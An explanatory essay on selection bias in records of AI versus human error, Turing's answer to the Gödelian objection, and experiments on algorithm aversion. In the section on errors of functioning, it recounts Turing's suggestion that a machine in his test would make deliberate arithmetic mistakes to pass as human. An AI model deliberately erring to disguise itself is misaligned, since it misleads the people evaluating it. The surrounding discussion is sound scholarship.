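# Selection bias in reports of AI failure and the belief in human superiority over machines

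## How selection distorts the record of machine failures

Selection bias is a distortion that arises when the cases people see are not representative of all cases. It can affect polls and medical studies, because people who answer a survey or stay in a trial can differ from those who do not. It also affects how people compare themselves with machines, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), because machine errors and human errors are recorded differently. When a chatbot invents a court ruling or a driverless car hits a pedestrian, journalists write about it, readers share the story and volunteers add it to a public database of AI incidents. When a tired clerk copies a figure wrongly, a colleague usually fixes it without reporting it.

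People who judge from this record may overrate human performance and underrate machines. Researchers have studied this problem in forecasting, driving, medicine and law, with mixed results. In some settings people trust machines too much, and sometimes a few failures are a good reason to distrust a system. Telling these situations apart requires first knowing what a count of reported errors includes.

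### The parts of a count

Three quantities go into any such count. The denominator is the total number of tasks, miles or cases from which the errors come. The error rate is the share of those tasks that go wrong. The reporting rate is the share of errors of a given kind that become publicly known. Multiply the three and you get the number of errors the public hears about. To compare machines with people, divide one product by the other:

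(N_m × e_m × r_m) / (N_h × e_h × r_h)

Here N is the number of tasks, e is the error rate and r is the reporting rate, and the subscripts m and h stand for machine and human. Most people want to know e_m / e_h, the ratio of the two error rates, but they see the whole fraction.

Suppose a machine and a group of people each do a million tasks of the same kind.

| Invented figures | Machine | Human |
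|---|---|---|
| Tasks (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Actual errors | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Reporting rate (r) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Errors that readers see | 100 | 2 |

Readers see fifty machine errors for every human one, although machines make only one error for every four that humans make. Machines and humans handle the same number of cases, so the whole gap arises because a machine error is 200 times as likely to become public. A reader who knew that figure could recover the true ratio by dividing 50 by 200, which gives 0.25.

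Ignoring the number of tasks can mislead readers just as badly. If the machine does ten million tasks instead of one million at the same error rate, readers will see 1,000 machine errors and 2 human ones, even though the machine has not become any worse. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real AI incidents. They explain that a raw count depends on how likely people are to report incidents, how much the systems are used (exposure), and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. They estimate exposure separately from harm, a method borrowed from epidemiology, where researchers also work with patchy reports from populations of unknown size.

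### How many human errors reach the record

The reporting rate is hard to measure because unreported errors are missing from the count. Investigators have to find errors independently and then check how many of them appear in the official record. They have done this for hospitals and newspapers.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* comes from the inspector general of the US health department, whose staff had already identified harm to hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. They then looked for the same events in the hospitals' own incident systems, and half were absent. In many cases hospital staff did not regard the event as harm, or explained that they did not normally record such things. A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, follows 94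 events that the hospitals did capture. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them to outside authorities, and they reported 5. They volunteered another 7 of the remaining 79. So 12 of 94 left the building, and since the hospitals had missed about as many events as they captured, something like 6 in every 100 reached any outside body at all. (Harm is also a wider category than error: correct treatment injures some patients too.)

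Interviews suggest why so few incidents are recorded. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, spoke to 40 practitioners at a hospital in Ontario about safety problems that they could solve on the spot. Most fixed the problem and forgot it. They thought near misses were not worth reporting because no patient had been harmed. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of the wider literature, found that health workers considered frequent incidents too well known to report. Staff therefore have the least reason to report the most common errors, which contribute most to an error rate.

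Newspapers offer a cleaner test because they publicly promise to correct their mistakes. Slate reported in 2007 that Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, collected 3,600 local stories from ten American dailies and asked a main source in each to check the facts. About 69 percent replied. They found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the papers had corrected 23 of those stories, fewer than 2 percent. Of the 130 sources who said they had asked for a correction, four got one. Maier took the sources' word for what was wrong, and most of the errors were small, such as a mistaken title or age. *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* (Maier, 2009) reports that 97 percent of errors go uncorrected.

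Slate's columnist also cited *The New York Times*, which printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. By then the paper was inviting complaints by email and through a toll-free number. The columnist thought the paper had become better at finding its errors and saw the increase as a sign of rigour.

Maier's 2 percent happens to equal the machine's reporting rate in the invented example. If human errors were reported at that rate too, readers would see 400 human errors and 100 machine errors, which is the true ratio, because a low reporting rate does not distort a comparison when it is the same on both sides. But newspapers have a corrections column and hospitals have legal duties to report. Most ordinary work has neither, so its reporting rate is probably well below 2 percent, though the example's one in 10,000 is not a measurement.

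### How machine errors get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a public database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. A record has to exist and survive, and it has to reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Biases at each stage multiply. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it (an invented figure), one case in 64 would enter the database.

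Some failures are much more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues consider this likely when the harm is sudden, dramatic, new, clearly caused by AI and suffered by an English speaker with the means to complain, as when an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral. Their example of a case unlikely to be recorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

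The two best-known collections of AI incidents depend mainly on news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly by reading an article and sending it in. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, almost all of them from English-language reports, and that the press already favours surprising or controversial cases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose to American investors, likewise cautions that such databases overrepresent large,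 English-speaking firms.

The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident is a less obvious limit, but it matters more for comparisons. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated", which excludes the same mistake made by a person without software. Even if the volunteers worked perfectly, the database would lack the human failures needed for a comparison.

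A single database entry can also represent many errors. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many users. An estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations were behind those twelve entries, so counting entries would make the problem look far smaller than it was.

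Trends in reported failures would avoid this distortion if the reporting rate were constant, because the rate would cancel out when one year's count is divided by another's. Mengesha and colleagues rely partly, and cautiously, on this. But the rate may change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, points out that public attention to AI brings in more reports, while each failure may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

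### Why unusual errors make news

Most of these records start with an editor deciding what counts as a story, and editors prefer rare events. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares fifteen causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of the deaths but received 7 percent of the coverage. In *The New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. The pattern was much the same at all three outlets, despite their different politics.

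Our World in Data explains that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. Each murder, however, is a new story about particular people. Human error at work is routine in the way heart disease is. Everyone knows that people misread forms and take wrong turnings, so readers learn nothing from another report of it. Machines that make the same mistakes are still a novelty, at least for now.

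Bad news also draws more readers than good. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These are small changes to a rate that averaged only 1.39 percent, and Upworthy specialised in clickbait. Still, the effect gives publishers a reason to report failures rather than uneventful successes. It would apply equally to a story about a careless surgeon, so it helps to explain why failures make news, but novelty has to explain why so many of the reported failures involve machines.

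### From the record to the belief

A lopsided record does harm only if people base their judgments on it. The availability heuristic is the classic account of how they might. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, listeners heard lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of 99 other listeners asked which sex was more numerous, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

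In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including R, appears more often as the first letter of a word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people said first place was more common for most of the letters. Words that begin with R are much easier to think of than words with R in third place. Tversky and Kahneman considered ease of recall a reasonable clue to frequency, because frequent things are usually easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example memorable.

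Heavy coverage of machine failures may inflate people's estimates of how common they are. The best-known evidence for a link between coverage and estimates comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans how many people die each year of various causes. They concluded that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimate deaths from quiet ones such as diabetes, and they suggested news coverage as a possible reason.

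That conclusion has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three, but people's estimates were biased toward them only in the original American data. The combined data were about seven times more likely if people misjudged dramatic and quiet causes alike than if they misjudged them differently. The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. People seem able to discount examples they know come from the news.

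It is uncertain how far this applies to machines. Nearly everyone has known somebody who died of heart disease. Someone who uses a chatbot every day likewise has their own experience of its successes and mistakes, and may disregard the headlines. But someone who has never sat in a driverless car may have only news stories to go on. A biased record is therefore a reason to suspect that people's beliefs are biased, but the beliefs still need to be checked.

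People can wrongly prefer human work because they overestimate the machine's error rate or because they underestimate the human one. The invented machine errs in 0.5 percent of tasks, and people err in 2 percent. Ann has read the hundred reports and thinks the machine errs in 5 percent of tasks, though she is right about people. Ben is right about the machine but thinks competent people err in perhaps one task in a thousand. Both would mistakenly give the work to a person. Publishing the machine's measured error rate would correct Ann, but Ben already accepts that figure and needs to see a measurement of people's error rate.

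Ben's error is easy to overlook because it comes from an absence of reports rather than from a vivid example. The better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person, may also contribute. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err, could push both of them further in the same direction.

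### Selected successes

Selection can also make machines look better than they are. A company that demonstrates a product chooses what to show. In another invented case, engineers film a robot trying to fold twenty shirts and post only the clip of its one success. Viewers see a flawless performance from a machine that failed 95 percent of the time. Sellers choose advertisements and customer testimonials in a similar way.

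Owners of AI systems also have incentives to keep failures quiet, and Mengesha and colleagues list these among the reasons incidents are missing from the databases. The law requires little public disclosure. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to report serious incidents involving certain systems to the authorities, but it does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI covers only a handful of developers and the gravest events, and it does not require public disclosure either. If the invented machine instead erred in 4 percent of tasks, twice as often as people, and only one in 40,000 of its errors became known, the public would hear of one machine error and two human ones, and would overrate the machine.

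The missing quantities are recorded in some places. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends obtaining audit data and near-miss logs from the organisations that use the systems. Near misses are failures that somebody caught before they took effect. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting them, and healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised equivalents. Without such data, an analyst can only put bounds on the true rate of harm, and those bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents rises.

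## Turing's reply to the claim that machines must fail

Ann and Ben were wrong about error rates, and a measurement could correct them both. An older argument for human superiority seems to make measurement unnecessary. Theorems of mathematical logic show that every computer must fail on some question, however well engineers build it. Proponents of the argument conclude that the human mind can do something no machine ever will.

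Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had proved one of these theorems himself, answered the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then replied to nine objections, including this one, which he called the mathematical objection. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, remembered that Turing wrote the article quickly, as propaganda for taking computers seriously, and sometimes giggled as he read parts of it aloud.

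### What Gödel and Turing proved

A formal system is a list of starting assumptions together with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if the rules never yield both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For each such system he constructed a statement about numbers that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved this statement, it could also prove that the proof exists, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic, and it would then contradict itself. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, so the statement is true.

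Turing's theorem applies directly to computers. He imagined asking yes-or-no questions of a computer with unlimited memory, so that it could not fail merely by running out of space. Some of these questions describe a machine and ask whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. Every computer answers at least one question of this kind wrongly or never answers it.

A sketch shows why. Call the computer M, and let an engineer build a second machine, D, that contains a copy of M. Whatever anyone asks D, it runs M on one fixed question, "Will D ever answer 'Yes' to anything?", waits for the result and gives the opposite answer. (Programmers have a standard technique for including a program's full description in the program itself, so D can contain a question about D.)

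- If M answers "Yes", D always answers "No", so M was wrong.
- If M answers "No", D answers "Yes", so M was wrong.
- If M never answers, D never answers either. The correct answer was "No", and M did not give it.

The engineer can add the right answer about D to M's program, but that produces a different computer, which fails on a question about a different D.

The theorem shows that each machine must fail on at least one question, but not how often it fails. M could still correctly answer every question that anyone has a practical reason to ask. The failure is also an extreme case of selection, because the engineer studies M's design and then builds a question that M is bound to get wrong.

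### Turing's answers

Turing's short answer was that the theorems establish limits for any particular machine, while people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He did not think this answer settled the matter. Someone who watches M answer the question about D knows that the answer must be wrong, and Turing granted that this produces a real "feeling of superiority".

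Turing thought the feeling of superiority deserved little weight because people so often give wrong answers themselves, though he gave no figure for how often. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes an example that the computer scientist Drew McDermott brought into this debate. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must differ. Nobody had designed the problem to make him fail, but his proof was faulty, as Percy Heawood showed eleven years later.

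Turing also asked elsewhere for fair play for machines. He observed that people give a mathematician another chance when he blunders while trying a new technique, but would probably not give a machine one. Psychologists have since tested this in forecasting experiments. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a talk from about 1951 later printed in a journal, Turing (1996) added a reason for leniency. He believed that mathematicians risk mistakes because they can find entirely new methods, and that the most reliable people seldom find really new ones. A machine built never to give a wrong answer must sometimes give none. If its designers let it guess, it will make some mistakes, as mathematicians do, and may find some new results.

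Turing's remaining answer was that a person who finds a question M fails on has scored a "petty triumph" over only one machine, and another machine may well answer it correctly. He wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but there might also be other machines cleverer than those people.

Turing suspected that behind much of the opposition lay a wish to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and ideally that it is necessarily superior. He expected this wish to be strong among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do, and he thought it called for consolation rather than refutation. The wish does not make the argument wrong, but it may explain why a theorem about every possible machine appealed to people more than a comparison of error rates would have.

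### Generalising from familiar machines

Other critics told Turing that he would never make a machine do some particular thing, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. They usually gave no reason, and Turing guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, built for one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that.

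Turing attributed many of these limitations to small memories. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare, but the computer at Manchester stored about 165,000 binary digits. He compared the critics to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

This is selection bias, even though no journalist or database has filtered the sample. The man has observed his machines accurately, and complete statistics on every existing machine would have misled him in the same way, because all of them were built before large memories were available. Even a perfect record of present failures can therefore be a poor guide to what later machines will do.

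Turing read a remark by Ada Lovelace in this light. In 1842 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of her time gave her no reason to think a machine could originate anything. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could in principle have done so too.

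The argument removes a reason for thinking that machines cannot do something, but it does not show that they can. It also applies to optimists who conclude from a few years of rapid progress that machines will soon do everything, because they too are relying on a short stretch of history.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Critics also claimed that machines cannot make mistakes, which is odd given the proof that they must. Turing took this to mean that an interrogator could identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the test would make errors on purpose. One of the sample exchanges in his article contains such an error, which he does not mention. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621 instead of the correct sum, 105721.

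Turing thought that the complaint confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers usually discuss idealised machines, which by definition cannot make such errors. An error of conclusion happens when a machine's output is meaningful but false. A machine in perfect order could repeatedly print "0 = 1". More realistically, it could generalise from a limited number of observations, which must sometimes lead to false conclusions.

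M's wrong answer about D is an error of conclusion. A chatbot's invented court ruling is usually one too, since no part of the system has broken. A faulty sensor in a driverless car causes an error of functioning. An engineer can repair the sensor, but no repair will ensure that a method that draws uncertain conclusions never draws a false one. For errors of conclusion, it therefore makes sense to ask how often people make them on the same task.

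### What Lucas and Penrose replied

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought Turing had missed the point. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that a machine has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so someone could write them down as a formal system. Everything the machine can produce as true then corresponds to a theorem of that system. Gödel's method yields a statement that the machine cannot produce, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concluded that the person cannot be that machine. Adding the missing statement, or even a routine that adds such statements for ever, creates a new machine, and Gödel's method then yields another true statement that the new machine cannot produce.

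Lucas answered Turing's remark about petty triumphs by saying that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He argued that anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean a particular machine, so it is enough to find one thing that a mind can do and that machine cannot, even if a different machine could do it. This seems right as a reply to Turing.

Lucas also addressed human error, arguing that people's contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. In Turing's terms, he was treating them as errors of functioning. He pointed out that people drop a contradiction when they notice it and do not assert everything, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove every statement, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

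The physicist Roger Penrose made a similar distinction in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that mathematicians can correct their mistakes by their own standards, and that these mistakes do not count against the truths they regard as "unassailable". Lucas and Penrose are right that making a mistake is different from being unable in principle to do something. A clerk who gets one sum in a hundred wrong may be able to do any sum with enough time and checking, while a pocket calculator that never makes a mistake still cannot do anything outside its design. Counting human mistakes therefore cannot show that human reasoning has a limit of Gödel's kind.

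### Knowing one's own consistency

The standard reply, which Lucas discussed in his article and credited to Hartley Rogers and Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's theorem shows only that a system's Gödel statement is true if the system is consistent. A sufficiently strong machine can also prove this conditional. To outdo the machine, a person must know that the system is consistent.

An onlooker who believes M never gives wrong answers may reason that M must stay silent about D, so D never answers "Yes", and the correct answer is "No". But if M is less reliable than the onlooker believes and answers "No", then D answers "Yes", and both M and the onlooker are wrong.

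People can have good grounds for trusting a simple system that they understand well. But Lucas's argument concerns a system that is supposed to be a complete model of his own reasoning, so to know that it is consistent, he would have to know that he is consistent himself. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency. So if Lucas is a machine, he cannot prove that he is consistent, and if he simply asserts that he can know it, he comes close to assuming that he is not a machine.

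Lucas replied that a mind can use informal arguments from outside any given system, and that people must assume their own consistency to think at all. But that assumption can be false even if thinking requires it. Lucas himself noted that the common-sense notion of a set had turned out to be inconsistent. He was confident that people would remove any further contradictions as they found them, but that does not show that none remain.

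Penrose's 1994 argument has the same problem. A mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all her reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to falsehoods, so F is sound too, and so is F with the added assumption that she is F. She therefore knows that the Gödel statement of this enlarged system is true. The enlarged system is supposed to cover everything she can work out, but it cannot prove this statement, so F cannot capture her reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest step was her knowledge that she is sound, and argued that claiming to know this leads to a contradiction by itself. McDermott raised Kempe's proof at this point and complained that Penrose was vague about what "unassailable" meant. A mathematician who accepted the proof in 1885 would presumably have had trouble saying which of her beliefs were unassailable.

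People's errors give them a reason to doubt that they know their own reasoning to be consistent, and Lucas's and Penrose's arguments both require that knowledge. This is not quite how Turing used human error, which cannot show that people have a limit in principle.

Other critics questioned whether people are free of such limits. Paul Benacerraf argued that the system behind human reasoning might be too complex for anyone to construct its Gödel statement. Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and answered it with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting this sentence, so it is true, but only other people can consistently assert it.

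Gödel concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the incompleteness theorem does not rule it out.

Turing's short answer still stands, since nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. His remarks about human error and petty triumphs are a reply to anyone who takes a machine's failure as a sign of human superiority, but they do not refute Lucas, who made no such claim. He called the question on which the machine fails "rather niggling, even trivial", and he expected people to build machines that outdo human minds at many things. Even if Lucas was right, a hospital choosing between a doctor and a diagnostic program would still have to find out how often each is wrong.

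## Forecasting experiments: losing trust after seeing an error

Turing suspected that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. Psychologists came to test this while trying to explain why experts kept declining to use statistical formulas that kept beating them at forecasting.

In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasters with formulas on questions such as how students would perform and who would violate parole. The formulas did better. Robyn Dawes, also a psychologist, later gathered evidence that experts did worse than simple linear models, which multiply each fact about a case by a weight and add up the results. A pooled analysis published in 2000 covered 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average.

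Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that experts in Meehl's day were sceptical of his findings, but that decades passed before anyone tested this mistrust experimentally. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *When People Don’t Trust Algorithms*, Berkeley Dietvorst, who ran the best-known tests, traced his interest to Dawes's papers. He recalled that Dawes's formulas beat the experts even though they were very simple and often not properly calibrated.

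### Watching the model before betting on it

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with about 2,400 people. They suspected that people turn away from an algorithm mainly after watching it make mistakes.

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They saw details from real applications, such as test scores and interview ratings, and predicted how successful each student had been, as a percentile of the class. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same details.

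The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group watched the model forecast how 15 students would do and learned after each forecast how the student had actually done. A second group made 15 forecasts of its own, with the same feedback. A third group saw both sets of forecasts side by side, and a control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then made ten forecasts for money, with $1 paid for each one within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. The counts below come from *An example data analysis*, which reanalyzes the original data. The confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from Dietvorst and colleagues.

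| Forecasts seen beforehand | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model at work cut the share who bet on it from about two thirds to a quarter. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people any keener to hand over to the model. Yet the model was the better forecaster. In the paid round it missed by 22 percentile points on average and the participants missed by 27, so betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average and betting on themselves $1.38. (The stakes were small, and 40 cents may not have concentrated many minds.)

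Some people in the group that saw both had a good reason to bet on themselves, because they happened to beat the model over the 15 practice forecasts. But the model had a smaller average error than 61 of the 90 people in the group, and 69 of the 90 bet on themselves. So at least 40 people bet on themselves after seeing the model do better than they did.

Dietvorst and colleagues say that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their experiments did not match individual mistakes, however. The model's errors were smaller on average, which makes the asymmetry more striking.

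The same drop appeared when participants ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by about 4 ranks on average and the participants by about 8. The effect was weaker in this task, and in a first run with 410 people it was no longer statistically significant among those who had seen the model win. A repeat with 1,036 people found it in that group. In another experiment, people chose between betting on the model and betting on a stranger who had taken part earlier. More of them bet on the model than when they could bet on themselves, but those who had seen it forecast were again less willing to, so pride in one's own judgment is only part of the explanation.

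### The same advice under two labels

Two thirds of the people who had seen no forecasts chose the model, which suggests little aversion to algorithms. Logg and colleagues started from this result. They use "algorithm appreciation" to mean giving advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm, and they measured it by keeping the advice the same and changing only the label.

In one experiment 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw a piece of advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound short of the truth. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both were true, since the algorithm consisted of taking the average.) Logg and colleagues then calculated how far each person had moved:

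weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from a person. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guessed 183 pounds and was then advised 163 would settle on 174. The averages were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 for guesses about whether two strangers would get on romantically. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to predict the romance result. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give the algorithm less weight than the person.

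These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the experiments were designed differently. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between a model and a human, usually themselves, and let some of them see how wrong the model had been. Logg and colleagues let people blend the advice with their own guess, compared one outside adviser with another, and never revealed any errors. When they reused the airline task without showing any past performance, 88 percent chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Logg and colleagues point out that people misquote the 2015 experiments when they say these proved a general distrust of algorithms.

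People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that the advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that an algorithm had based it on 314 people's guesses. A single stranger's guess is about as good as one's own, so the ideal weight is 0.5, and people gave it 0.24. Logg and colleagues argue that an average of 314 guesses should get a weight of 1. People gave it 0.34, which fell further short of the ideal than the weight they gave the stranger's guess. Seventy national security professionals heavily discounted all advice, and with algorithmic advice their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay participants.

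In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), 87 people managed flood defences over ten rounds, using identical water-level forecasts that they believed came from either an algorithm or an expert. The first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30 percent of their starting tokens. The later ones were good. People did not abandon the algorithm more sharply than the expert after the bad forecast, and over the following rounds their use of the algorithm grew more. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Unlike the admissions officers, participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they could weigh one bad forecast against a longer record.

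### The appeal of being exactly right

A person might prefer the less accurate forecaster even after correctly judging which one is more accurate. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argue from nine studies with 4,820 people that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12.

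An invented example shows why this favours the human. A formula misses by 4 every time, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half, an average miss of 5. Suppose annoyance grows with the square root of the error. The formula then causes an annoyance of 2 every time, while the person causes none half the time and about 3.2 the other half, or 1.6 on average. Anyone who feels this way will prefer the person, though the person is less accurate. Many standard statistical methods square errors instead, which would favour the formula, with an average squared error of 16 against the person's 50.

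According to Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst teaches, participants offered two models with the same average performance preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to miss badly. In other studies, the two researchers made the outcomes harder to predict and gave the algorithm the best possible strategy each time. People switched to their own forecasts as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Dietvorst explains that human forecasters appeal to people because "they could knock it out of the park".

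If this is right, better technology will not always win people over, because no forecaster can predict largely random outcomes almost perfectly. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 more studies that fit the pattern. Dietvorst suggests several possible causes, including that people remember forecasts roughly, as right, almost right or wrong, and that contests often reward only the winner.

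The explanation is incomplete, however. In the 2015 airline experiments, people in every group thought the model was more likely than a human to be perfect. Even among those who thought the model was more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63 percent of those who had not seen it forecast bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a survey of a representative sample, found no sign that people mind each additional algorithmic error less than the one before.

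### Combining hundreds of experiments

Two reviews published in 2025 pool experiments on whether people prefer humans or AI. Both measure the preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. A negative d here means people favoured the human.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average gap in favour of humans (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to the human is more favourable than about 58 percent of responses to the AI. The gap varies widely, and their published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives a plausible range of −1.20 to 0.78 for a new experiment.

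The aversion has shrunk over time, above all in people's judgments of how competent or accurate the AI is:

| Year of publication | All responses | Judgments of competence and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 0.02 |

The latest experiments in the set date from 2023, and only 14 results come from the earliest period. Researchers may also have changed what they ask about, so a shift in attitudes may not fully explain the trend.

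Zehnle and colleagues go further and call the resistance "often an artifact of how researchers study it". Some of their figures support this well. The four fifths of results that compare the AI with a human expert average −0.27, while those that compare it with a non-expert average 0.01. Experiments that show each participant both the human and the AI find about twice as much aversion as those that show only one. The evidence on realism is weaker. They report that effects shrink as experiments come closer to real life, but field settings, real incentives and measures of actual behaviour each make no statistically clear difference on their own. Only 21 of the 440 results come from the field.

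The average was −0.53 when the experiment presented the AI as worse than the human, −0.23 when it presented them as equal, and −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, when it presented the AI as better. Most results (275) came with no such information. People also objected less to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05) than to AI that acts largely alone (−0.28). This fits with *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can adjust its forecasts.

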